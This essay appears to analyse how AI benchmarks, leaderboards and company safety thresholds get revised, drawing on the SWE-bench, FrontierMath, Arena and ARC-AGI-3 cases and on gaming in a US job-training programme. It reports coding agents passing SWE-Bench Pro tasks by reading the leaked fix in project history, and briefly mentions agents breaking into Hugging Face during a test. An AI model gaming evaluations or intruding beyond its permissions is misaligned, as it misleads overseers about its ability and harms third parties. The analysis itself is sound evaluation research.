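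Publishing the alternatives, as METR did, makes it harder for an evaluator to pick the one that favours a particular company without anyone noticing.

### A new human baseline for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. A system scores higher by solving each level in fewer actions, relative to a human baseline. The original baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, and the formula squared the system's efficiency relative to that baseline, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

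On 14 April 2026, 20 days after the launch, the ARC Prize Foundation changed the baseline to the median player on each level. It also raised the maximum score per level from 100% to 115%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

Suppose the second-best player finishes a level in 20 actions, the median player in 30 and an AI system in 60. Changing the baseline from the second-best player to the median player raises the system's score on the level from 11% ((20/60)²) to 25% ((30/60)²). Every score below the cap is multiplied by the same 2.25, so the order of those systems on that level stays the same. But the multiplier is larger on levels where the median player was much slower than the second-best, so those levels now count for more and the overall order could change.

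ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the revision. First, on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the best possible result unattainable, and a very tight baseline gave that luck too much effect on the score. Second, the old cap meant that a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100% overall. Fixing these problems was sensible, but the new baseline also lowers the standard from a strong player to a typical one.

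The new cap also changed what a perfect score means. ARC Prize still says that 100% means an AI beat every level at or above the median human's efficiency, but a score of 115% on one level can now make up for 85% on another. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines a perfect score as human-level efficiency averaged across the private games, which fits the new rule better.

According to ARC Prize, the revision raised scores by about half a percentage point for both humans and AI. That is trivial for a person who scores near 100%, but ARC Prize (2026) reported that frontier AI scored 0.26% at launch. When scores are that low, even a small fraction of a point could reorder the leading systems, and a single average can't show whether it did. The foundation also released new versions of 15 of the 25 public games on the same day, so systems tested on those games before and after 14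 April faced different tasks as well as different scoring.

### Changing how results combine

A benchmark can also change its ranking without touching any individual result. Stanford's HELM moved from ranking models by mean win rate to ranking them by mean score. A model's win rate on a task is the share of the other models it beats, and the mean win rate averages this over all tasks. The mean score simply averages the model's own results. The two rules can disagree, as in this invented example:

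| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90 | 60 | 60 | 70.0 | 33% |
| Model Y | 70 | 62 | 62 | 64.7 | 67% |

Y leads on win rate because it narrowly wins two tasks, while X leads on mean score because of its large lead on the first. Win rate also depends on which other models are included. If two new models each score 80, 50 and 50, X's win rate rises to 78% and Y's stays at 67%, so X takes the lead. The order of two models can therefore change under mean win rate, but not under mean score, without any revision or new result for either of them.

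However, the mean score may be easier to game. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) uses HELM's results for 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a question-answering benchmark, to calculate how many subjects a developer would have to train on directly to reach first place. The median model would need 44.5 subjects under mean win rate and 16 under mean score. A large gain on a subject where the model is weak raises its mean score a lot, but its win rate on that subject stops rising once it beats every rival.

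Gordienko and colleagues assume that training on a subject's test data puts the model first on that subject and doesn't change its other scores. Their results measure how exposed each rule is to such training. They are not evidence that anyone has trained on these tests or would do so more often under the mean score.

A scoring rule can also give a few bad results too much influence. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, examined SWE-fficiency, which tests whether agents can make software run faster. Under its official rule, a submission's ten worst tasks, out of 498, made up 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in its score. When the researchers limited the penalty for very poor results, six of the eight submissions changed rank and 8 of the 28 pairwise orderings reversed.

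They also ran the same software on four types of cloud machine. SWE-fficiency and two similar benchmarks supply a reference solution for each task, which should run clearly faster than the original program. Across the four machine types, the reference solutions met their benchmark's own standard in every run for 411 of SWE-fficiency's 498 tasks, but for only 11 of SWE-Perf's 140. Most of SWE-Perf's reference solutions barely changed the running time, so small variations could erase the improvement. Re-scoring old submissions on new machines may therefore change some verdicts even if the written rules stay the same.

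### Italian universities and rules announced in 2010

Italy's first national research assessment covered 2001–2003. In each discipline, a university submitted one output for every four researchers, so it could do well with a few excellent researchers. The next assessment covered 2004–2008 and required the two best outputs from every researcher, which rewarded a good average. The government announced this rule in 2010, after the period had ended.

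Abramo and colleagues scored the universities' 2004–2008 publications in eight scientific disciplines under both sets of rules. They used citations instead of the expert reviewers in the real assessment, and compared each paper with Italian papers from the same year and field. For the old rule, they took each university's most-cited papers, up to one for every two staff members because this period was longer. For the new rule, they took each researcher's two most-cited papers.

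In physics, 58 of 59 universities tied for first under the old rules, but only 2 of 60 did under the new ones. Both gave full marks to any paper in the top 20% by citations. The old rules sampled 5.8% of all physics papers, so almost every university could fill its quota with papers from that top 20%. The new rules sampled 22.6% and deducted half a mark for each missing paper.

Suppose a university has 40 physicists. Ten have two excellent papers each, and the other 30 have only one paper each, just above the national median. Under the old rules, the university submits the 20 excellent papers and scores 1. Under the new rules, it needs 80 papers. It gets 20 marks for the excellent papers and half a mark for each of the 30 others, but loses half a mark for each of the 30 missing papers, so its average is 0.25. A second university, where every physicist has one excellent paper (1 mark) and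 one good one (0.8 marks), scores 1 under the old rules and 0.9 under the new ones.

An AI evaluator would make a similar change if it switched from counting a system's best attempt at each task to averaging all its attempts. A developer that had worked on getting occasional excellent results would then do worse than one that had worked on reliability, and neither could go back and change what it had worked on.

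Abramo and colleagues asked whether universities lost out because they had followed the rules they knew. Their results show only that this could happen. Because 58 universities tie for first place, the ranking can't show which of them had followed the old rules most closely, and the study has no data on how universities spent their money. The comparison also mixes the effects of changes to the sampling rule, the penalty for missing papers, and the marks for weaker papers. For example, a paper at the 45th percentile earned 0.6 under the old rules and nothing under the new ones.

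Using citations adds more uncertainty. Earlier research found that citations and expert reviews agree fairly well in the sciences, but reviewers may still distinguish between papers in the top 20% by citations. The simulation also assumes that universities always submit their most-cited work, which they can't reliably identify soon after publication. Both problems probably exaggerate the number of ties under the old rules, and Abramo and colleagues accept that their method may explain part of the flattening.

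The financial consequences in Italy were small because funding based on research assessments made up only 4.9% of university income in 2010. England gave no such funding to universities in the bottom quarter. Abramo and colleagues calculate that under England's system, in some disciplines, a quarter of the universities rated top under the old rules would have received nothing under the new ones. The United Kingdom also set rules late, with plans to publish detailed criteria in 2011 for research done from 2008 to 2012.

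### What to publish with a revised score

These cases support a few fairly easy habits. The simplest is to name each version of the metric and attach that name to every score. One version number may not be enough. *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark for software that turns text into numerical representations. Its maintainers version the tasks, datasets, models and code separately, and record which versions produced each result.

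A metric's version label should change whenever the same behaviour could receive a different score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* separates versions 1.0 and 1.1 and lists the March correction in a dated log, but still calls the corrected results version 1.1. Someone who finds two different version 1.1 horizons for one model has to know about the log to understand why. MTEB's maintainers similarly confused and frustrated regular users by putting incompatible changes into releases that looked minor.

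An evaluator should also publish the old and new scores of every system side by side, as τ²-bench did for its banking repair. Listing the changed verdicts makes the table much more informative. In this invented example, each system has 200 results:

| System | Old score | New score | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 85% | 15 | 5 |
| B | 78% | 78% | 12 | 12 |
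| C | 81% | 21% | 0 | 120 |

The revision changed 24 of B's results, which the scores alone don't show. C's large drop might be a real effect of the new rules, but 120 changes in one direction look more like the telecom fault, so the evaluator should investigate before publishing. A column for results that never reached the grader would have revealed HAL's problem.

If the evaluator can apply the new rules to every old result, one table with both scores is enough. If it can't, it should keep the old and new results in separate tables, as τ²-bench does with release 2.0.0. It can still run a few systems under both versions to give readers some idea of the difference. Readers shouldn't use those few systems to convert the other systems' scores, because the effect of a revision can vary widely between systems. METR's revision raised some horizons by half and cut others by more than half.

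The evaluator should also check the re-scoring, and can start by applying the old grader to the saved records, which should reproduce the published scores. When Liu re-graded one model's banking results with release 1.0.1, the pass rate was 24.74%, the same as the official figure. For the HAL study, Liu also recalculated the results with independently written code. Re-grading software should stop when too many replayed actions produce responses that differ from the recorded ones. Even a loose limit would have caught the telecom fault, where every call to a customer's tool failed.

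Re-running models requires a different check, because each model may need its own set-up. When MTEB's maintainers began to verify results that developers had reported themselves, some models scored much lower than reported. Chung and colleagues found that the BGE models needed a short prefix added to the text, but the benchmark's software did not yet support this. Once the maintainers added the feature, they could reproduce the reported scores. Developers can spot mistakes of this kind quickly if they see their new results before publication. To prevent lobbying, the evaluator can limit developers' comments to set-up errors and publish any changes it makes in response.

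## How AI benchmarks and safety thresholds have been revised

Re-scoring shows which systems gain from a revision, but not how the evaluator came to make it. Understanding that requires knowing what fault appeared, who decided how to respond, who stood to gain, how much notice developers got, and what happened to the old scores. Conflicts of interest are common in AI because the companies with the money and skill to find faults in a benchmark are often the ones it ranks.

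### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from a problem that someone reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and that the project's programmers later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. It passes if the changed code passes all the hidden tests, which are taken from the project.

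In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* presented a cleaner version of SWE-bench, which the company had made with the original authors. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Developers soon reported scores on the new version in most major model releases.

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required one way of writing the solution, such as a function name that the task never mentioned. In 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the task description, and the remaining seven had other faults.

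Even if every task outside the audit was sound, those 82 flawed tasks would still be 16.4% of the benchmark. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, had earlier estimated the share of flawed tasks at 5–10%.

Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the results page of another testing company, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% in September 2026, although no model could score above 83.6% if the 82 tasks were impossible. A score of 97% means 15 failures, so the model passed at least 67 of the 82, unless the tests had changed in the meantime. A model can pass a test that requires an unmentioned function name by remembering the name from training or by guessing what a programmer would choose, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

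OpenAI found evidence that models had memorized some of the tasks. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task and up to 15 turns to draw the answer from three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their official solutions. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini produced the solution with the correct line numbers. This proves that the models had been exposed to the material, but not how much the exposure raised each model's score, which anyone comparing them would need to know.

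OpenAI audited tasks that its o3 model had failed, which is where overly strict tests turn up. Tests that accept wrong answers would mostly be among the tasks o3 had passed. The audit is therefore good evidence that the benchmark marked some correct work as wrong, but weak evidence about whether it accepted wrong answers.

Better tests could have replaced the overly strict ones in SWE-bench Verified, but nobody can remove the answers from models that have already seen them. That is a reasonable case for retiring the benchmark instead of repairing it. OpenAI didn't control the public leaderboards, but it stopped reporting its own scores, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. Developers who were tuning a model to Verified at the time got no warning.

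OpenAI had little ranking advantage to lose at that point. In Vals AI's table, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 78.0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month, scored 78.2%, a difference of one task.

Epoch AI and Vals AI treated their old scores differently. Eleven days before OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI had upgraded its testing software, raised its token limits and re-run key models, which improved their scores significantly. Its default graph now leaves out all results from before that upgrade, and Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed". Vals AI kept testing new models until September, then archived the benchmark because the leading scores were all close to the maximum, and left the results online. A benchmark that has become too easy can still have ranked older models correctly, but leaked answers cast doubt on old scores too.

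### SWE-bench Pro

Within a day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks from the replacement, made with the help of Claude. Many tests barely checked the feature the task asked for, and one wrongly required an "is not one of" operator to behave like "is one of". Another programmer, who had audited the whole set, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable and had reported this to the maintainers but got no reply.

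Evaluators still used SWE-Bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, compared models on the benchmark's 731 public tasks in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, and the analytics firm Artificial Analysis included it in an index of coding agents. In May 2026, the data company Datacurve found that some agents were passing tasks without solving them. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, each task came with the project's full history, including the correct fix, and Claude had been reading it. Datacurve sells a rival test, DeepSWE, so it had a commercial interest in finding faults. The fault was real, but it could have been avoided by deleting the later history, as Epoch AI does before it runs SWE-bench Verified.

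Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its index in mid-June. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, then rose from 65 to 76 points, although Codex itself hadn't changed. It overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. Codex had scored only 31 on Pro. If Pro counted for a third of the index and DeepSWE took the same weight, a DeepSWE score of 64 would account for the 11-point rise.

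The new index has also changed. Version 1.5, described in Artificial Analysis' *Methodik des Coding Agent Index*, averages DeepSWE with two other tests. Version 2.1, described in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, omits DeepSWE and includes a test called FrontierCode-AA.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published on 8 July 2026, retracted the company's recommendation of Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final call, judging 200 (27.4% of the benchmark) broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. Unlike the February audit, this one also looked for tests that were too lenient, and the engineers found many more of them than the agents did.

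"Broken" covers errors in both directions. The best score on Pro was 80.3%, or 587 tasks. The engineers considered 249 tasks broken, which left only 482 others, so the top model must have passed at least 105 of the broken ones.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol the next day. It scored 64.6% on Pro, against 80% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Willison (2026), in *GPT-5.6*, suggested that this might help explain the audit's timing. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* also noted the coincidence.

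The audit looks sound to me in substance, though its timing was convenient and the suspicion is fair. OpenAI published the unflattering score, and the retraction was a little embarrassing because it had recommended Pro five months earlier. People with no stake in GPT-5.6 had also already found the same kinds of fault.

The audit does not establish which model is better. If both scores cover the 731 public tasks, Fable 5 passed 113 more than Sol. All, some or none of that lead could come from the 249 broken tasks. If all of it does, the two models tie on the rest. OpenAI reported the share of broken tasks but did not compare the models without them. That comparison would have addressed the suspicion better than any account of the method.

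### Choosing a different benchmark

Developers can report a different benchmark instead of revising an existing one. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they released models in 2025. Of 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% in only one release. Some of this variety is legitimate, since image models need different tests from code models. But the variety also means that dropping an unfavourable test attracts little attention.

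An alternative to retiring a benchmark is to keep updating its material. *CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) rates AI tools that comment on programmers' code by collecting new comments from GitHub every day and checking whether the programmer acted on them. The procedure stays the same while the material changes, so there is no fixed set of answers to leak.

However, the scores can still reflect a tool's old behaviour. When the tool Qodo switched to a new version, 66% of the data in the measurement window still came from the old one, which scored 13 points lower. Conflicts of interest also remain, as two of the paper's contributors work at Greptile and Augment, which make code-review tools.

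### FrontierMath and its funder

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from experts. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for it, and that neither organisation disclosed this until December 2024, when OpenAI presented its o3 model with FrontierMath among the headline results. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

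This arrangement gave OpenAI an opportunity that its competitors lacked, and outsiders couldn't allow for it because they didn't know about it. Branford and Kraft think the arrangement undermines the whole idea of evaluation. That seems too strong, because Epoch AI said it had withheld a set of problems from OpenAI, and nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the others.

In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in the hardest tier, which originally had 50. Epoch AI found and corrected the faults in its own benchmark, which poses less of a conflict of interest than OpenAI auditing tests on which it competes.

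Even an honest correction can favour the funder. If one answer in ten in the official key is wrong and the errors are spread evenly, a model that can solve 90% of the problems loses nine points, while a model that can solve 10% loses one. Repairing the key therefore helps the strongest model most. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected tier that September and then solved the last remaining problem, after which Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The best score at the tier's launch in July 2025 had been about 5%, on the original problems. Most of that rise must be real, because a model scoring 5% was also failing many sound problems, but the two scores are not directly comparable.

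### Arena and the Llama 4 variant

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised second place on Arena, the vote-based leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena. The ranking was for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model, which differed from the version people could download. Arena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the experimental version to please human voters. Arena released more than 2,000 of the contested comparisons, promised to update its policies, and added the downloadable version, which came 32nd.

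Branford and Kraft report that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the results had been "fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

Three weeks after Llama 4's release, Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which argued that the problem went well beyond one model. Arena let some companies test unreleased versions privately and publish results only for the ones they chose. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open models combined had received less than 30%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models Arena also ranks.

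Picking the best of 27 versions raises the rating even if all of them are equally good. On average, the highest rating will be about two standard errors above the true one. With a standard error of 10 points, that adds 20 points, enough to turn an even match into an expected 53% win rate. Fresh votes after release would gradually remove this advantage, but not the effect of a real difference in style. If the company releases a different version from the one it tested, the fresh votes are for the wrong model.

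Arena replied that the study contained factual errors, that every developer was free to submit more models, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public couldn't use. It was more receptive to the criticism of how it divided comparisons among models. Its argument about unreleased models has some merit, since a score is hard to check when nobody can try the model. But Arena could publish how many versions each company had tested without publishing their scores, and readers could then discount the winner's score accordingly.

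The April policy change was more a correction than a new aim, because most readers had already assumed that a listed model was the one they could get. However, Meta had used the word "experimental" in its disclosure and could say that no published rule forbade what it did.

### Two results for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, ARC Prize published two results on the same day for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose human baseline it had changed that April. The results came from different harnesses, the programs that give a model the state of the game, pass on its moves and manage how much of the earlier play it has access to. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing long records of play.

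A common harness may lower the score of a model that its developer built to work with a particular kind of memory, while a developer's own harness may account for some of the performance that people credit to the model. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models, but a customer who will use OpenAI's features anyway might reasonably care more about the 99.9% figure.

Because ARC Prize published both results, it didn't have to replace the old measure or change any old scores. Together, the results also showed that nearly all the points Astra lost under the Standard harness depended on the set-up. The drawback is that a company will quote the number it prefers. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, which is true only of the 99.9% result. That result is also weak evidence of Astra's lead until competitors have had the same chance to use their own adapters.

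Meta and OpenAI both got a high score from a special configuration, but ARC Prize labelled OpenAI's configuration and reported the ordinary result beside it.

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Benchmark scores also inform safety decisions. OpenAI tracked coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets which safeguards a model needs before release. Tests that reject correct work understate a model's ability, which is more dangerous in this setting than overstating it.

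In policies of this kind, a company names dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and states what it will do when a model crosses one. The company also runs most of the tests and faces the consequences if a model fails them.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to pause the training or deployment of more powerful models if the required safeguards weren't ready. The 2024 version loosened this somewhat by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic publicly acknowledged the risk. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied its third level of safeguards to a model, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The change may have been sensible, since few companies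 could stop such insiders from stealing a model, but its timing raises the question of whether Anthropic eased the requirement because it couldn't meet it.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's general promise to pause. Anthropic would now hold back only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The policy instead relies on published plans, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and regular Risk Reports. It keeps the tests for dangerous capabilities and mainly changes what Anthropic does in response to the results.

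Anthropic defended dropping the promise by pointing to competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone while others raced ahead wouldn't help anyone. Anthropic argued that a pause by a more careful company could make things worse if less careful ones set the pace. Dropping the promise may also leave Anthropic with less reason to make its models look weak on the tests.

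Critics replied that a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep, and that Anthropic had removed the promise as that time approached. Chris Painter of METR, which produces the time-horizon estimates, worried that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Another difficulty is that Anthropic itself judges whether it has a significant lead.

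The two sides disagree about whether one company's pause would lead other companies or their governments to slow down. If it would, Anthropic's old promise to pause was very valuable, but otherwise its main effect was to make Anthropic lose its position. Neither side has much evidence, because no company had made a long pause that anyone could study.

Other developers have similar escape clauses. OpenAI's April 2025 revision allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it must say so publicly. Google DeepMind noted in its February 2025 framework that some safeguards lose much of their value unless the whole field adopts them. The next version, in September 2025, was stricter, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation.

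OpenAI's revision also changed the rule for its highest risk level. Under the 2023 framework, the company couldn't develop a model further if it still rated "critical" after safeguards. The 2025 version instead requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the critical level in cybersecurity. It began a limited release two days later, with the full cyber capabilities open only to a small group. The old rule might have permitted this too, since it applied to ratings after safeguards, but the new one permits it more clearly.

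Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after a group of its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. In September, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Outside evaluators could make it harder for a company to soften a threshold unnoticed, if they are free to publish what they see.

### Motive, opportunity and cause

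In cases like these, it is fairly easy to show that someone could have gained from a revision. OpenAI's July audit discredited a test on which OpenAI was behind, and Anthropic relaxed a promise that might have cost it money. But a company with a motive can still be right, and SWE-bench Pro would have the same faults no matter who reported them.

Timing is weak evidence too. If OpenAI audited benchmarks whenever it was losing, its audits should cluster before launches in which it trails. The July audit fits this pattern but the February one doesn't, and one match in two is about what chance would produce. The record is also selective, because people write about revisions that change the rankings on a famous leaderboard, but rarely about faults that maintainers quietly left unfixed.

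Establishing whether a revision reduced gaming is even harder. Scores might fall after an evaluator closes a loophole because the cheating has stopped or because the new tasks are harder. With SWE-bench Pro, evaluators could separate these explanations by running the same agents on the same tasks with and without access to the project's later history. The difference in scores would show how much the agents gained from reading the answers, but not whether developers then looked for another loophole. Finding that out would require results from several later models and some idea of what those developers would have done under the old rules.

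The safety policies present the same problem, because a single company's history can't show whether a promise changed its behavior. Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause in February 2026, yet in August it reported that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. The promise may never have restrained the company, or the company might have paused sooner and for longer if the promise had still been in place.

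## Field evidence from job training and car emission limits

A US job training programme gives unusually good evidence of how people respond when an evaluator keeps fixing a metric. Its centres had to record when each trainee left, so researchers could see how the centres timed those exits to suit the rules. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, follow the programme through about 20 years of revisions.

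### A measure that depended on the exit date

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 gave more than 620 local centres wide freedom over which poor job-seekers to admit and how to train them. The US Department of Labor gave modest budget increases to centres that did well on a few performance measures. The programme aimed to raise trainees' long-run earnings, but nobody can directly observe what they would have earned without the training. An experiment that estimated this at only 16 centres took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million.

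The Department therefore relied on a cheaper measure, the employment rate, which was the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre closed their case. It compared each centre's rate with a standard adjusted for the local labour market and the kinds of people the centre served. For example, a centre with a standard of 64% and an employment rate of 65% earned an award.

Centres chose when to close each trainee's case, which was a weakness. The Department had tried out similar measures, without financial rewards, near the end of an earlier training programme. Some centres had then kept cases open for two or three years after the last contact, because a trainee couldn't count as a failure until the case was closed. Under the new programme, centres had to close a case once the trainee had received no training services for 90 days. The Department didn't want to require immediate closure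 because a trainee might need a few weeks to find work.

An AI evaluator would have the same problem if an agent's attempt counted only after the developer marked it finished. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard stored ungraded attempts as failures, which was unfair to one program but gave nobody a reason to leave a failing attempt open.

### Waiting up to 90 days for a job

Centres timed case closures within the 90 days to their advantage. If a trainee had a job on the last day of training, the centre usually closed the case at once, because people in the programme often lost their jobs soon after finding them. Otherwise, the centre kept the case open until the trainee found work or until the 90th day, whichever came first.

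Courty and Marschke estimate that employment rates would have been about 20% lower, on average, if centres had measured them on the day training ended. A centre that reported 65% would have reported about 52%.

Some of that difference may reflect real success, since training can help a person who takes a month to find work. The bias comes from ending the measurement at the first good result. If trainees move in and out of work and have a job on half of all days, a check on any fixed day would find half of them employed. A centre that could check on three days and stop at the first success would report 87.5% (1 − 0.5³) if a trainee's job status on each day were independent of the other days. The real figure would be lower because jobs last for a while, but the extra checks would not improve the trainees' prospects. Choosing the best of many private versions on Arena inflates a score in the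 same way.

### Saving failures for a better year

The Department calculated the employment rate separately for each year. Centres waited for trainees to find work, so they usually ended the year with unemployed trainees whose cases were still open. They could close these cases that year or, within the 90-day limit, leave them for the next year.

A centre's best choice depended on how its year had gone. In this invented example, three centres each have a standard of 64%, 200 closed cases and ten unemployed trainees left.

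| Trainees with jobs, out of 200 | Employment rate now | Rate after closing the ten cases | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 70.0% | 66.7% | Close them, since the centre still meets its standard |
| 130 | 65.0% | 61.9% | Hold them, since closing them would lose the award |
| 110 | 55.0% | 52.4% | Close them, since the award is already lost |

The first and third centres start the next year with ten fewer failures, without losing an award. Courty and Marschke found this pattern in the programme's records. Centres typically closed the cases of unemployed trainees sooner when they were far above or far below their standard than when they were close to it. This is better evidence of gaming than the waiting itself. Centres could have waited in order to help trainees, but how long a trainee needs support does not depend on how close the centre is to an award.

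The timing may also have done harm. The centres that used it most had the smallest earnings gains per trainee, and Courty and Marschke think that watching the caseload so closely took staff and money away from training. That is plausible, but another possible explanation is that badly run centres trained people poorly and relied more on timing to make up for it.

An announced revision can lead those being evaluated to move results between periods for the same reason. If centres had learned that next year's award would be out of reach, they would have done best to record every success this year and delay recording as many failures as possible until the next. An evaluator that compares the last scores before a revision with the first scores after it could mistake this shift for an effect of the new metric.

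### Following trainees for three months

In 1990 the Department began to replace the exit-day measures with follow-up measures, which covered trainees' employment and earnings in the three months after they left. Investigations by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had suggested that the old measures encouraged centres to find trainees jobs quickly instead of teaching them lasting skills. One of the new measures counted the weeks a trainee worked during the three months, which made the exact exit date less important.

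The Department also dropped a measure of cost, which divided a centre's spending by the number of trainees who had jobs when they left. The measure's designers had wanted to reward efficiency. But each centre had a fixed budget, so it could improve the ratio only by having more trainees in work on their exit date. This gave centres another reason to seek quick placements and avoid longer training.

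Courty and Marschke surveyed 16 centres by telephone in early 1994 to find out how they had responded to the follow-up measures. Three centres declined to take part, and 11 administrators answered the questions about the follow-up period. Nine of the 11 said their staff had begun to monitor trainees between the exit date and the end of that period. One centre called former trainees in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. Another called in week 10 and urged anyone without a job to get one by week 13. Others offered childcare, transport or clothing allowances, or asked employers to be patient with a new worker.

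Much of this was probably useful to the trainees. Childcare can keep a parent in work, and someone who gets through the first three months may stay for years. But the administrators said they offered no placement or counselling after the third month and didn't contact the person again. The new measures had apparently led centres to support people for 13 weeks longer, but not to care what happened to them after that.

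The survey is small and has no comparison group of centres that stayed under the old measures, and most administrators answered from memory. Still, they had little reason to invent a habit of stopping at week 13, since it doesn't flatter them.

Courty and Marschke suggest measuring each trainee's employment on a random date within a long window. Centres would know the rule but not the date, so they would have reason to help people stay in work throughout. Unlike drawing a few tasks from a large test, this adds no noise compared with using a fixed date, because the evaluator still checks each trainee once. However, the evaluator must wait for the window to end before calculating a score.

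### Should the evaluator keep revising?

Courty and Marschke conclude that a performance measure needs careful monitoring and perhaps frequent revision, because the people being measured learn more about it than its designers can. A caseworker deals with exit dates every day, while an official in Washington sees only totals. The designers discover a loophole after centres have used it, close it, and then have to watch for the next one.

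Testing a measure before using it doesn't solve this. A study might find that the centres with the highest employment rates also raise earnings the most, which would make employment look like a good measure. But once employment determines budgets, the easiest way to raise it may be to time trainees' exits, and the centres that do this most may be the ones that train people worst. Courty and Marschke's *Dynamics of Performance-Measurement Systems* (2003) models an organisation that has to use a measure to learn how easily people can game it.

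The history fits this account, but Courty and Marschke name other possible explanations: changes in the Department's political agenda, pressure from lobby groups and random reactions to bureaucratic events. They say they found no evidence for any of these in the changes they studied, yet they also mention that sellers of classroom training had lobbied against the cost measure. Those firms sold relatively expensive courses and stood to gain when the Department stopped rewarding low costs. The Department may have learned that the measure was harmful, given in to lobbying, or done both.

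The Department also left its measures largely alone for ten years after the 1990 changes, so the programme can't show what frequent revision would have done. It does show that each repair removed only some of the gaming. The 90-day limit ended cases that stayed open for years, and the follow-up measures made exit dates less important, but centres adjusted to both. Unlike the firm in Li and colleagues' model, the Department repaired weak points only after they appeared, and caseworkers kept most of what they knew about the rest of the system.

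Changing what a measure counts also differs from raising the level people must reach. Courty, Heinrich and Marschke (2011), in *Setting the Standards*, warn that large or continual increases in a standard can damage its credibility and lead people to give up or look for unproductive ways to meet it.

When a new law replaced the programme in 2000, the measures changed again. The follow-up period grew from three months to six, and the Department began to survey trainees and employers about their satisfaction and to compare trainees' earnings before and after training. The old measures had rewarded centres for choosing people who would have found work anyway. In a sample of 6,500 trainees, between a quarter and a third already had a job when they started.

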